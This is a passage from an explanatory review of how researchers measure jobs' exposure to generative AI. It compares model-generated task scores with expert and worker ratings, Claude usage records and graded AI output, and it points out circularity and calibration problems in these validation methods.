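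After extending the compromise scores to all 2,861 surveyed tasks, Gmyrek and colleagues built a system to score new ones. For each new task, they gave GPT-4o the scores of the 30 most similar tasks and of 100 tasks from the two ends of the scale. They tested the system on tasks they had held back from these examples. For tasks the experts had reviewed, the correlation with the existing scores was 0.895 and the mean absolute error was 0.049. For tasks whose scores the models had inferred from similar tasks, the figures were 0.796 and 0.068.

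The first correlation is almost identical to the ensemble's 0.894 in the Civil Service, but it measures something different. GPT-4o had helped to settle the ILO scores that it then predicted, and it was given examples to work from. The researchers also adjusted the prompt until its performance satisfied them, so the figures may slightly overstate how well it works. The results show that the system can reproduce the ILO's scores consistently, but this check could not test whether a language model would reach the experts' view unaided.

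The experts' influence is clearer in the ILO's revision of its earlier index, for which GPT-4 had scored the tasks in 2023. Of 3,265 task entries in ISCO-08, 364 had scores that changed by more than 25%. Gmyrek and colleagues compared the old and new scores for these and voted on which was more reasonable. They still disagreed on 64, which they settled by discussion. They concluded that the 2023 scores for tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, some as high as 0.9, were too optimistic, because two years of experience with the tools had shown that people still had to do much of the work.

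This review concentrated on tasks for which the old and new scores differed, much as Eloundou and colleagues collected extra labels where people and GPT-4 disagreed. This uses experts' time efficiently, but it misses tasks that both versions gave the same wrong score. Reviewing a random sample of the unchanged tasks would give some idea of how common such errors are.

### What a fair test needs

Mouchel and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind but did not count it as evidence. They selected tasks that their index and the 2023 benchmark labelled differently. Four people (three from outside the project) and three language models from outside the ensemble then chose between the two labels. The labels appeared in random order, and the judges did not know which index had produced each one.

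The choice of tasks favoured the new index, even though the researchers hid the source of the labels. They had picked tasks that general annotators would easily understand and cases in which their own label had a visible advantage. The tasks also came from an earlier version of the index. A win for the new index would therefore not show how the two indices compare on a typical task where they disagree.

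The benchmark's side of the comparison was also wrong. The researchers had averaged the scores of all the occupations that include a task and rounded the result to the nearest class, instead of using GPT-4's label for the task itself. These averages correlated at only 0.63 with the real task labels. If a task such as writing reports belongs mostly to manual occupations, its benchmark label could become E0 even if GPT-4 had labelled the task E1, and the judges would then have rejected a label that GPT-4 never gave.

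The language models were also poor judges because they were 2026 models applying the same rubric as the models in the index. Their votes might show only that the index's labels match what a 2026 model would choose under that rubric. Human judges who read that rubric would also lack some of the information they need to assess the labels GPT-4 produced under the 2023 version.

Mouchel and colleagues describe a better test. It would draw disputed tasks at random from the finished index and use GPT-4's actual task labels. Judges would see each pair twice, in opposite orders, so that a habit of choosing the first option could not affect the result. The annotators would have experience in the occupations concerned.

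Such a test would show which index is better on tasks where the two disagree. To estimate either index's overall accuracy, researchers would also need to include tasks where the two agree. Annotators would need to score each task without seeing any label, because if they only chose between two labels, they could not indicate that both were wrong.

*How are AI agents used?* (2026) compared model and human answers on a related problem, matching software tools for AI agents with O*NET task categories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the matching first, and fourteen people then did it themselves without seeing the model's answers. For individual tools, agreement was 74% and kappa was 0.57. For the servers that group the tools together, agreement was higher, at 78%, but kappa was only 0.32. The percentages alone would suggest that the model did better on servers.

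Annotators also need to know which workplace to imagine. For *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had a language model classify the same O*NET tasks for 124 economies, taking local conditions into account. In low-income economies, 43.2% of task-country pairs counted as exposed under the US classification but not under the local one. These are a model's judgements about automation in general, so they do not establish what is feasible in any country. But they suggest that two experts could score the same task very differently if one pictured an office with digital records and the other pictured one with paper files.

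The Civil Service test meets several of these conditions, with independent scores, a common rubric and a single employer. Its main gap is that the people who scored the tasks were not chosen on the basis that they did the jobs, a problem Eloundou and colleagues had already identified in 2023.

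## Whether model scores agree with workers' ratings

Workers know things about their tasks that an AI specialist may not, such as how often a routine case turns out to be difficult and how long it then takes. But they may know little about AI, and pride in their job or fear of losing it may affect their answers.

Agreement also depends on what researchers ask workers. In some surveys, workers estimated how far AI could automate a task. In others, they said whether they wanted AI to do it, how meaningful the work felt, or how much time AI had already saved them. Only the first question measures exposure, so model scores can differ from workers' ratings simply because the two measure different things.

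### What workers know and what may bias them

Suppose a visa caseworker processes ten applications a day. Eight are complete and take 10 minutes each, while two have missing documents and take 80 minutes each, for a total of 240 minutes. If AI halves the time for the complete applications but doesn't speed up the others, it saves 40 minutes, or 17%. A specialist who pictures a complete application would estimate a saving of 50% and might choose E1. The caseworker would know that the saving is below even the 25% threshold that Henseke and colleagues used.

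That advantage is smaller if the caseworker has never used the technology. Troszyński, Berg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,168 Polish workers in December 2024 for *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy*, a report on generative AI and the Polish labour market. Only 9.4% said their workplace had introduced generative AI tools. When asked for the greatest opportunity from using AI at work, 42.6% could not name one. In separate interviews, frequent users described specific savings, such as producing text or graphics in hours instead of days. People who rarely or never used the tools spoke about time savings in general, often hypothetical terms.

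Workers' inexperience with AI could bias their ratings in either direction. Someone who knows AI only from the news may think it can do almost anything, while someone who gave up on an early chatbot may think it can do very little.

Fear of losing their jobs could also push workers' ratings up or down. Workers who suspect that managers will use the answers to cut jobs have a reason to give low ratings, while those who already feel threatened may overestimate what AI can do. *Future of Work with AI Agents*, which surveyed 1,500 US workers and had 52 AI experts rate automation, warns that some workers may have held back honest answers because of concerns about job security or surveillance.

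However, negative comments about AI do not always indicate bias. In the same survey, 28.0% of workers expressed fears, concerns or other negative feelings when asked how they imagined using AI in their work. Of these workers, 45.0% doubted that AI was accurate, capable or reliable, and 23.0% feared losing their jobs to it. The doubts about reliability may be useful information for scoring exposure.

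Workers' pride in a task and enjoyment of it are harder to separate from their knowledge of it. Some workers in the arts, design and media said they would accept help with repetitive work but did not want AI to create content. A designer might believe that AI produces poor layouts because the layouts are poor, or because the designer enjoys making layouts more than any other part of the job.

Researchers can reduce these problems by asking workers only about what they know. Henseke and colleagues had British workers rate how important each activity was in their own job, and used models for the judgement about AI. The workers' ratings served as weights, so two people in the same occupation could have different exposure scores. Workers don't need to understand AI for this, but they also can't correct errors in how a model interprets an activity. Researchers can also have experienced workers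 grade finished AI output, as in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026).

### The ILO's worker survey

The ILO's current index began with workers' own estimates of exposure. According to Troszyński and colleagues, 1,640 Polish workers from all the main occupational groups rated tasks from 0 (generative AI had no potential to automate the task) to 100 (it could automate the task fully). The survey covered 2,861 tasks, about a tenth of those in Poland's national classification of occupations. At least 20 people rated each task, so the average participant rated more than 30.

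Participants may have rated tasks that were not part of their own jobs. They received tasks connected with their occupational group, but these were the broadest groups in ISCO-08, which classes doctors, teachers and engineers together as professionals. A teacher could therefore have rated an engineer's task without the engineer's experience or an AI specialist's knowledge of the technology.

Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted the workers' ratings before using them in the index. For the 608 tasks that experts also reviewed, they replaced the ratings with the compromise scores, which they then used to correct the ratings of the other 2,253 tasks automatically. GPT-4o used the results as reference scores when it rated new tasks. For example, if most of the tasks similar to a new one had scores near 0.6, that was a good reason to score the new task near 0.6 too.

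How much of the workers' opinion survived depended on the task. The compromise scores for four of the largest revisions imply these weights:

| Task | Workers | Experts | Compromise | Implied weight on workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welding | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Running a card game | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 17% |
| Estimating a household budget | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0% |
| Keeping records of classes with children | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 48% |

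In two of the four cases, the workers' rating did not affect the final score. These cases are extreme, and workers probably had more influence where the experts broadly agreed with them.

The high rating for welding is more likely to come from a mistaken idea of the technology, shared by many workers, than from guessing. They may have been thinking of welding robots, for instance, although the question was about generative AI. Random guesses on a scale from 0 to 1 average 0.5, so guessing would raise a low score. But about five in six workers would have had to guess to produce the average of 0.43, if the rest had agreed with the experts' 0.05.

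Guessing cannot explain the disagreement over the record-keeping task, because the workers' average of 0.16 was further from 0.5 than the experts' average. The workers may have underestimated AI. They may also have known that most of the work is watching the children and deciding what to record, which AI could not do for them.

The researchers later used these reference scores, together with their corrected ISCO-08 scores, to rate all 29,753 tasks in the Polish classification. Average scores from the Polish tasks had a correlation of 0.92 with those from ISCO-08, which Troszyński and colleagues present as evidence that the method is reliable. The correlation shows that the method gives consistent results for two different task lists, but the same system scored both lists from overlapping reference scores, so any mistake in those references could affect both.

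The changes in scores since 2023 also can't be used to measure how far workers disagreed with GPT-4, because experts, newer models and the researchers' own review all came between the workers' answers and the published scores, and any of them could have caused a change. A direct test would compare the workers' original averages for the 2,861 tasks with scores from a model that had not seen those averages. Researchers could then check whether the model's scores were closer to the workers' ratings or the experts' on the 608 tasks that both groups rated.

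### What workers want AI to do

The workers' ratings in *Future of Work with AI Agents* are not well suited to such a comparison, because workers were mainly asked what they wanted. Workers and experts rated the same 844 O*NET tasks. The experts rated how well current AI could automate each task. Workers rated, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), how much they would want AI to take over the task if it could do all of it. Before that, they rated how much they enjoyed the task and how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do it.

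The question tells workers to assume that AI can do the whole task. Someone who answers "not at all" may therefore believe that the task is fully exposed. Dividing the tasks by high and low ratings gives four groups:

| | Workers' wish for automation is high | Workers' wish for automation is low |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate AI's capability high | 43.1% | 31.6% |
| Experts rate AI's capability low | 12.7% | 12.6% |

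The 31.6% are tasks that AI may be able to do but that workers would rather keep. They don't show that the experts overrated those tasks, because the workers were stating wishes, not rating exposure. Likewise, a gap between a model's exposure scores and workers' wishes is not an error in the scores.

Across the 844 tasks, the rank correlation between workers' desire to hand a task over to AI and experts' ratings of AI's ability to do it was 0.17. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks that they enjoyed (−0.28) or that made them worry about their jobs (−0.22). Both correlations are stronger than the one with capability, though none of the three is strong.

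The correlation of 0.17 is low partly because workers disagreed so much with each other. After the researchers allowed for differences in age, education, attitudes to AI and other characteristics, only about 5% of the remaining variation in wishes was between tasks, and the rest was between people rating the same task. With about eight ratings per task, roughly what the survey provided, the average wish has a reliability of only 0.30. If the average of two experts has a reliability of 0.70, as their alpha of 0.539 suggests, the highest correlation we could expect is about 0.45. The result is still low, but it should be judged against 0.45 rather than 1.

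Ratings could depend more on who answered than on which task they rated. Workers who most strongly associated AI with suffering gave ratings about 0.4 points lower than those who most strongly rejected the idea, other things being equal. The typical difference between tasks was about 0.26 points. A survey that happened to recruit more people hostile to AI could therefore make automation look unpopular for every task.

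The researchers repeated the analysis on 238 tasks on which workers agreed with each other and whose average ratings were far from the overall mean. The share of variation between tasks rose to 40.5%, but selecting tasks this way would raise the figure even if the ratings were no more trustworthy. The four groups of tasks kept similar shares, which is more informative. For example, tasks with high capability but a low wish for automation made up 31.1% of the smaller set.

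A second question was more closely related to exposure. Workers rated how much collaboration between themselves and AI each task would need to be completed effectively, from H1 (AI handles the task alone) to H5 (AI needs continuous human involvement). Experts used the same scale. The two groups chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than experts for 47.5% of tasks and less for 25.6%.

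Although the researchers call the workers' answers a "desired" level, the question asks what the task needs. Workers may have chosen higher levels because they knew about exceptions that the experts had missed, or because they wanted to stay involved. Workers who chose H3 or above also gave reasons, which give some help in separating these explanations. The options included that the task requires specific knowledge, which is a claim about the task, and that it involves high-stakes decisions the worker would like to control, which is at least partly a wish. Comparing the experts' ratings only with those of workers who gave the first kind of reason would better test whether experts underestimate the need for people.

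Workers' and experts' ratings can differ widely at the ends of the scale. Experts put most tasks of computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents at H1. Editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5, whereas experts gave that level only to mathematicians and aerospace engineers.

### A language model as an extra worker

If a model can predict what workers would say about a task, researchers could survey a few hundred people and use the model to estimate the remaining ratings. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, tried this with ratings of how meaningful tasks are. They recruited 202 US workers on the survey platform Prolific and kept 171 tasks that at least three participants knew very well. The workers answered 33 questions about each task's meaning, including whether it seemed pointless, gave them freedom, made them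 happy or helped them build relationships. Another 12 questions asked what traits an AI system should have, such as being straightforward or polite. A separate group of 197 developers answered only the questions about AI traits.

GPT-4o then answered the same questions in the role of a worker or developer in the relevant occupation. The researchers calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC) among the human raters, and again with GPT-4o added. As a control, they shuffled GPT-4o's ratings so that their overall distribution stayed the same but they no longer belonged to the right tasks:

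| Human raters | ICC, people only | ICC with GPT-4o | Gain | Gain with shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 0.634 | 0.742 | 0.108 | 0.079 |
| Developers | 0.629 | 0.673 | 0.044 | 0.016 |

For workers, nearly three quarters of the gain also appeared in the control with shuffled ratings, so that part did not depend on GPT-4o understanding the particular task. Ranjit and colleagues attribute it to more stable variance. The remaining gains, 0.029 for workers and 0.028 for developers, were both statistically significant, which is evidence that GPT-4o's answers contained some information about individual tasks. But they were much smaller than the headline increase from 0.634 to 0.742.

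The researchers also found that GPT-4o's ratings differed from a worker's by 1.10 points on average on the five-point scale, while two workers differed from each other by about 1.02. The model was almost as close to workers as they were to one another, but this is an easy standard to meet. If workers' ratings of a task were spread evenly from 1 to 5, two workers chosen at random would differ by 1.6 points on average, yet a model that always answered 3 would differ from a worker by only 1.2. Ranjit and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's ratings were more uniform and more optimistic in some sectors.

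A more useful check was to repeat the main analysis with human ratings alone. Using GPT-4o's ratings for thousands of tasks, the researchers had found seven qualities that differed between more and less exposed tasks. Six of the seven differences also appeared in the human ratings. The difference in whether a task required new ideas or creativity did not, so the finding that AI affects creative tasks most has less support from workers' ratings than the other six findings do.

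None of this validates a model's exposure scores, because neither the workers nor GPT-4o rated exposure. Ranjit and colleagues took exposure from a patent-based index and counted a task as exposed if it was in the top quarter. A model could accurately predict which tasks make people happy and still misjudge which ones AI can do.

Some of the qualities are relevant to exposure, however. Five questions covered human abilities such as recognising emotions, benefiting from meeting in person and making moral judgements. Under the 2023 rubric, tasks that need a lot of human interaction belong in E0. Large disagreements between GPT-4o and people were also most common on these five questions, with gaps of two points or more in 2.92% of cases, compared with 0.87% overall. For example, GPT-4o considered preparing survey data for computer analysis to be routine, while one human rater thought it involved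 creativity and moral judgement. A model that overlooked the moral judgement would probably rate the task as more exposed than the rater would.

### Expected changes and time saved

Studies that compare workers' own exposure ratings with independent model scores for the same tasks are hard to find. Surveys more often compare whole occupations and measure expectations or time saved instead of exposure.

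Troszyński and colleagues matched 1,757 of the workers in their December 2024 survey to the ILO index. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to expect major change:

| Exposure of occupation in the ILO index | Expect AI to affect jobs in their industry greatly or completely within five years | Say AI is affecting their own position in the labour market negatively |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 14% |
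| Minimal | 20.9% | 16% |
| Medium | 23.6% | 24% |
| High | 29.8% | 29% |

Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to expect a major effect on jobs in their industry, which agrees with the index, but the differences were modest. Even in highly exposed occupations, about 70% of workers did not expect such an effect. This does not necessarily contradict the index, because employers may be slow to adopt AI and a task can change without changing the number of jobs. The question also covered the whole industry, so a factory welder might have been thinking about the accounts department.

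A question about speed was closer to what the rubrics measure. In highly exposed occupations, 54.8% of workers agreed that AI would help them do some of their tasks faster, compared with 45.2% of all workers. But workers could agree even if they expected AI to save only a little time on one task, so many in less exposed occupations could reasonably agree too.

Suh and Oh (2026) asked 5,512 Korean workers how much time generative AI had already saved them in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. Respondents chose their main tasks from a list for their occupation and reported how generative AI had changed the weekly hours they spent on each. Among people who had used AI in the previous week, working time fell by 3.8% on average, though about half reported little or no change.

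The pattern across tasks resembles what most exposure rubrics would predict. Of the 156 tasks with at least 30 respondents, 140 took less time on average and 10 took more. Problem-solving and data analysis had the largest time saving, at 11.8%, followed by tasks such as developing educational materials, at 9.8%. The tasks that took longer mainly involved physical coordination or handling customer complaints. Professional and administrative workers saved the most time, and manual, service and elementary workers saved the least.

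Workers in occupations with higher exposure also tended to save more time. The exposure index follows a 2021 method by Felten and colleagues, which links applications of AI to the abilities an occupation uses. It did not come from a language model's task ratings, so the result does not test a model as a rater.

The savings are much smaller than the 25% and 50% thresholds in the rubrics, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Suh and Oh define the time saved as a share of the worker's actual hours, while the thresholds apply to the time a single task takes. Someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week writing reports and halves that time with AI saves 2 hours, or 5% of the week, and the task would still meet the 50% threshold.

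Workers' estimates also depend on their skill. In the Korean survey, 20 more years of experience was associated with savings about 1.9 percentage points smaller. Raters using Eloundou and colleagues' rubric are supposed to imagine a worker of average expertise, so a panel of mostly veterans could report smaller savings than an average worker would see, even if every answer were accurate.

The accuracy of the Korean answers is unclear. Time saved had almost no correlation with reported changes in output (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure during the working day. This is plausible, but errors in workers' memories of their hours or output would also weaken the correlation. Timing the same people on the same tasks with and without AI would help distinguish the two explanations.

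## Checks against observed AI use and completed work

Ratings from language models, experts and workers could all agree on a task's exposure and still be wrong, because they are all opinions. Records of what people already use AI for and grades for work AI has produced depend less on opinion. Both support part of the pattern in the models' scores, but they don't help much in deciding whether the scores are too high or too low.

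### The objection about prior beliefs

A model that reads only a task description and a rubric gets no new information about AI. Its score comes from associations learned in training, which researchers call its prior. If the training text contained a lot of excitement about AI in law but hardly mentioned AI in plumbing, the scores might reflect that excitement rather than what current systems can do.

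Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that governments should not rely on such scores. Researchers publish the labels as measurements, but nobody can see what evidence each label is based on. Mouchel et al. want researchers to base scores on evidence from outside the model, publish reasoning that others can inspect, and rescore the tasks as AI changes.

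They also found that labels assigned without background evidence were unstable. Temperature is a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the label for more than 20% of O*NET tasks when the models had no background evidence, but for less than 1.6% when they had some. This consistency doesn't show where the labels come from, because strong associations from training would also produce the same label every time.

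### Scoring with retrieved evidence

To show that an alternative was practical, Mouchel and colleagues collected more than 34,000 news articles from 2025 and early 2026, along with about 19,000 abstracts of research on AI and work. They split the articles into passages and searched them separately for each O*NET task. A task statement alone is often too short to find anything useful, so each search also used the job title, the job description and related work activities. The search program looked for passages with a similar meaning as well as those with the same words. A second program then compared each promising passage with the query more closely, and the scoring model received up to six of the best.

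The prompt also included O*NET survey results about working conditions, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussion. It instructed the model to break the task into smaller steps before choosing a class. Three open-weight models labelled all 18,796 task-occupation pairs twice, once with this prompt and once without the extra material.

Mouchel and colleagues report that when the two labels differed, AI judges judged the one based on evidence to be better in over 72% of cases. In a sample of 200 disagreements, the majority of five human annotators chose the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the other label in 24.3%.

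The human result is weaker than it looks because the annotators were the authors and members of their research group. They saw the labels in random order and without explanations, but the extra material most often changed an E1 to E0 or E2, so anyone who knew the project could often have guessed which label had used it. Even so, the annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.36. The AI judges saw the explanations as well as the labels, and an explanation that cites news articles may look more convincing even if the label is no better.

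Many of the "evidence-based" labels had little evidence behind them. The search found a relevant passage for at least one task in only about 60% of occupations, and coverage was lowest in work such as production and construction. For tasks without a passage, the model relied on its prior, with some help from the survey results and instructions. News reports can also be promotional, and a low score for a manual job may mean only that journalists haven't written about AI in that job.

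Mouchel and colleagues also supported the new scores by arguing that they were closer to the recorded level of Claude use. By that standard, a model that scored every task near zero would look even more realistic. Low use doesn't show that a higher exposure score is wrong, because people can be slow to adopt a system that works well.

### The two-by-two experiment

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, published six months later, Mouchel and colleagues tested the effect of the background material more carefully. Seven open-weight models each labelled the 18,796 pairs with and without added context (retrieved passages, survey results and instructions). The researchers combined the seven sets of scores using either equal weights or weights calibrated to fit records of Claude use. They compared the four resulting versions with the benchmark, GPT-4's labels from 2023.

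The main statistic for ranking is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen task that people are known to use Claude for has a higher exposure score than a randomly chosen task with no record of such use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Version | Average score | AUC for Claude use | Correlation with Claude use, by occupation | AUC for non-physical tasks |
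|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 benchmark | 0.348 | 0.766 | 0.640 | 0.815 |
| No context, equal weights | 0.465 | 0.813 | 0.602 | 0.915 |
| No context, calibrated | 0.377 | 0.821 | 0.635 | 0.914 |
| Context, equal weights | 0.311 | 0.797 | 0.662 | 0.885 |
| Context, calibrated | 0.257 | 0.791 | 0.686 | 0.866 |

Context greatly lowered the scores. With equal weights, it cut the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million. But it did not help the models pick out the tasks that people use Claude for. The AUC fell slightly in both comparisons, and the drop from 0.821 to 0.791 was statistically significant.

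For whole occupations, context raised the scores' Pearson correlation with Claude use by 0.05 to 0.06, but the Spearman correlation stayed between 0.69 and 0.70 in all four versions. Context therefore changed the spacing between occupations' scores much more than their order.

These results partly address the objection about priors. Without retrieved evidence, the equally weighted models still ranked the used task above the unused one 81% of the time. Their priors evidently contain information about where AI is useful, although some of the models may have learned it from published reports about what people use AI for. The results don't address the objection about levels, because Claude use can't show whether 0.465 or 0.311 is closer to the truth.

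This time the search found at least one passage for 99.6% of tasks, far more than before, but the passages were not always useful. For a neuropsychologist's task of counselling families, it returned articles about career counselling, which the model marked as irrelevant.

Some of the new models' advantage over the benchmark came from finer scores. The benchmark takes only three values, so it produces many ties, whereas an average of seven models can take many values. When Mouchel and colleagues rounded the new scores to the same three values, the AUCs fell to between 0.748 and 0.788 and were no longer distinguishable from the benchmark's 0.766.

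The new versions still outperformed the benchmark among the tasks that the benchmark had rated as exposed. Even after rounding, their AUCs for these tasks were 0.598 to 0.639, against 0.543 for the benchmark. Among the benchmark's E1 tasks, for example, Claude use was recorded for 29.6% of those that the calibrated version with context kept in E1, 16.2% of those it moved to E2 or E3, and 8.6% of those it moved to E0.

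The last column of the table uses task labels from a study of Bing Copilot and no data from Anthropic. For that study, Tomlinson and colleagues had GPT-5 sort O*NET tasks into physical and non-physical ones and checked the results against human annotators. All four new versions separated the two groups better than the benchmark did, and context again made the ranking slightly worse.

However, this test is easy because the 2026 rubric requires models to choose E0 if more than half of the work is physical. A model can do well by recognising manual work and following that rule.

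### Why Claude use is an imperfect check

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic built the usage measure by matching work-related conversations and software requests to O*NET tasks. A task scores above zero only if it meets two conditions:

- The records contain at least 100 uses of Claude for the task, or about 0.0025% of the traffic.
- The task has a score of at least 0.5 in the 2023 benchmark.

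A task that meets both conditions scores between 0.5 and 1, and scores higher if people tend to hand the whole task to Claude instead of working on it with Claude.

Of the 16,956 tasks that Mouchel and colleagues matched, only 1,288 (7.6%) had a positive score. A zero can mean that AI is no help with the task, but it can have many other explanations. Workers may use another company's product, as lawyers often use specialised legal services, or their employer may not allow AI. The occupation may also be so small that its members could use Claude every day without reaching 100 records in the sample.

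The comparison is partly circular because a task can count as used only if it scores at least 0.5 in the benchmark. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), about 44% of tasks score below 0.5, so they count as unused however often people ask Claude to do them. As a result, no task that counts as used can have the benchmark's lowest score.

The size of this head start follows from the published figures. The AUC test covered 3,391 tasks, of which 257 had positive use. Of the other 3,134, the benchmark had scored 1,528 (48.8%) at zero. Every used task automatically ranks above every one of these. For the remaining 51.2%, the benchmark's AUC was 0.543, which is not much better than guessing. Its overall AUC is the weighted average:

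0.488 × 1 + 0.512 × 0.543 = 0.766.

The benchmark would still have reached 0.744 if it had ranked the remaining tasks at random, so nearly all of its apparent success at predicting Claude use comes from the filter.

The newer models did better without this help, so the gap understates their improvement. But the filter also makes it impossible to check the 170 pairs that the benchmark put in E0 and the calibrated version with context labelled higher. Even if people use Claude for those tasks, the usage measure won't show it.

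Other studies that borrow such measures have the same problem. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* uses a score that combines predicted feasibility with recorded activity, and warns that the score is not independent evidence of adoption.

Observed use doesn't prove exposure either, at least under a rubric that requires a 50% time saving. The calibrated version with context put 304 of the 1,288 used tasks (23.6%) in E0. One is a critical care nurse's task of documenting patients' medical histories and assessment findings. Claude may help write the notes without halving the time for the whole task, because the nurse still has to assess the patient. Some of these labels may be mistakes, but there is no way to tell which from the usage data.

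### Calibrating scores to Claude use

Mouchel and colleagues calibrated their index by finding the weighted average of the seven models' scores that came closest to the usage scores. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to 1. Because so many usage scores are zero, this method mostly favours models that give low scores rather than the most accurate models.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose nine tasks have a usage score of 0 and a tenth has a score of 0.9. Model A scores every task at 0.2 and model B scores every task at 0.4, so neither model's scores distinguish the used task from the others. The average usage score is 0.09, and the best fit puts all the weight on A only because 0.2 is closer to 0.09.

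Something similar happened with the real models. Qwen3 received 51% of the weight, and two others received none. Qwen3 also had the lowest average score, 0.205. The other six models' averages ranged from 0.288 to 0.369, and the usage scores averaged 0.067. When the researchers balanced the numbers of used and unused tasks, Qwen3's weight fell to 3%. It seems to have received most of its original weight because its scores were low, not because it ranked tasks better.

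Mouchel and colleagues tried to limit the pull towards zero by giving less weight to some unused tasks. If the models' average score for an unused task was 0.8, the task counted only 0.2 times as much as a used one. They reasoned that AI could probably do the task but people hadn't yet adopted it for that purpose. That is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that it adds a second circularity, because the higher the models score an unused task, the less it counts as evidence against their scores. Giving every unused task full weight would have reduced the number of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 30.1 million to 26.2 million.

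Calibration raised the correlation between the scores and Claude use across occupations from 0.662 to 0.686 when the models had context. The gain remained when the researchers chose each occupation's weights without using any of its tasks, which guards against fitting the weights to particular occupations. However, all the data still come from one platform.

Claude's users are concentrated in computing and other knowledge work, and the calibrated scores reflect this. Calibration lowered average exposure by about a third for the lowest-paid fifth of workers, from 0.127 to 0.086, but by only 15% for the highest-paid fifth. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated scores for describing what AI can do rather than who has adopted it.

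### Text similarity in the Civil Service

Ledingham and colleagues had no records of how civil servants use AI, so they compared Civil Service tasks with 680 O*NET tasks that Anthropic lists as commonly performed by Claude users in the UK. They used a language-processing model to turn the text of each task into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how close each Civil Service task was to its nearest match among the 680.

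The correlation between this similarity and the ensemble's exposure scores was 0.284 for tasks and 0.386 for vacancies. Similarity therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in task scores and 15% of the variation in vacancy scores. Average exposure rose steadily with similarity, and the 10% of tasks most similar to the list scored 44% higher on average than the 10% least similar.

Ledingham and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods agree. The relationship is positive and has no odd reversals, which is useful to know, especially because the similarity scores don't depend on the eight models. The statistical significance adds little, because with 2.7 million tasks even a tiny correlation would be significant.

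However, similar wording doesn't show that anyone uses AI for a task. "Explain the appeals process to a prisoner" could closely match a task about explaining legal procedures, although the officer has to do it in person. The similarity score also doesn't reflect how common each of the 680 tasks is among Claude users, so a match with a rare task counts as much as a match with a common one. These weaknesses would lower the correlation even if the exposure scores were perfect, so a correlation of 0.284 is not evidence that the scores are poor. The method can't distinguish good scores from mediocre ones or show whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

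### Grading completed work

A more direct approach is to give AI the work and ask experienced people to grade the result. The largest such study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, first used GPT-4 to screen 18,786 O*NET tasks and kept the 11,768 on which a language model could reduce the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of each task that included all the necessary information, and the researchers dropped 232 tasks that did not yield enough valid examples. That left more than 11,500 tasks, and the results so far cover 6,648 of them.

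The graders were people in the US with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They first confirmed that an example was realistic and representative, then graded answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. They used a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across 60,845 gradings of 41 models, 60.0% of answers scored 7 or more, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27.0% were better.

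The newest of the 41 models dates from August 2025, so these averages understate what current systems can do. Among the best models of each period, success on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Success rates were only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long.

Success rates by type of work may look surprising to anyone familiar with exposure scores:

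| Type of work | Answers usable without edits | Average time for a person (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 |

Repair work has a higher success rate than office work because the screening had already removed the purely physical tasks. Suppose a repair job and an office job have 20 tasks each, and 4 of the repair tasks and 18 of the office tasks pass the screening. At the success rates in the table, AI would produce usable work for about 14% of all the repairer's tasks and 58% of the office worker's. The success rate among screened tasks therefore does not measure the exposure of the whole job.

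The tests were also easier than ordinary work in some ways and harder in others. The models received every fact they needed, whereas a worker often has to find the facts first. But the models could not open files or use other software, and they had to keep their answers within 700 words.

### Comparing grades with exposure scores

The main analysis in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* does not compare success rates with exposure scores. The data would allow a partial comparison, but the study never tested the tasks that GPT-4 screened out, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was wrong to exclude them. The results for single tasks are also noisy. Each task has at most two examples with five answers each, and most answers seem to have had only one grader. With ten independent grades and a true success rate of 60%, the measured rate would typically be off by about 15 percentage points. Averages over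 many tasks would give a fairer comparison.

Testing whether an AI answer is usable without edits also does not measure how much time it saves. Suppose a report takes an hour to write, and a worker needs 20 minutes to correct an AI draft. The draft fails the test, but it saves two thirds of the time, so the task would count as E1. If an e-mail takes five minutes to write by hand and the AI version takes four minutes to check, the AI version could pass the test and the task would still be E0.

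Other tests of completed work cover fewer occupations. *GDPval* (2025) compared models' output with professionals' own work in 44 occupations. The strongest models of the time came close to matching the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model had a low win rate in some other sectors. Lund and colleagues point to the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real remote-work projects, as a way to measure what AI can do instead of what annotators think it could do.

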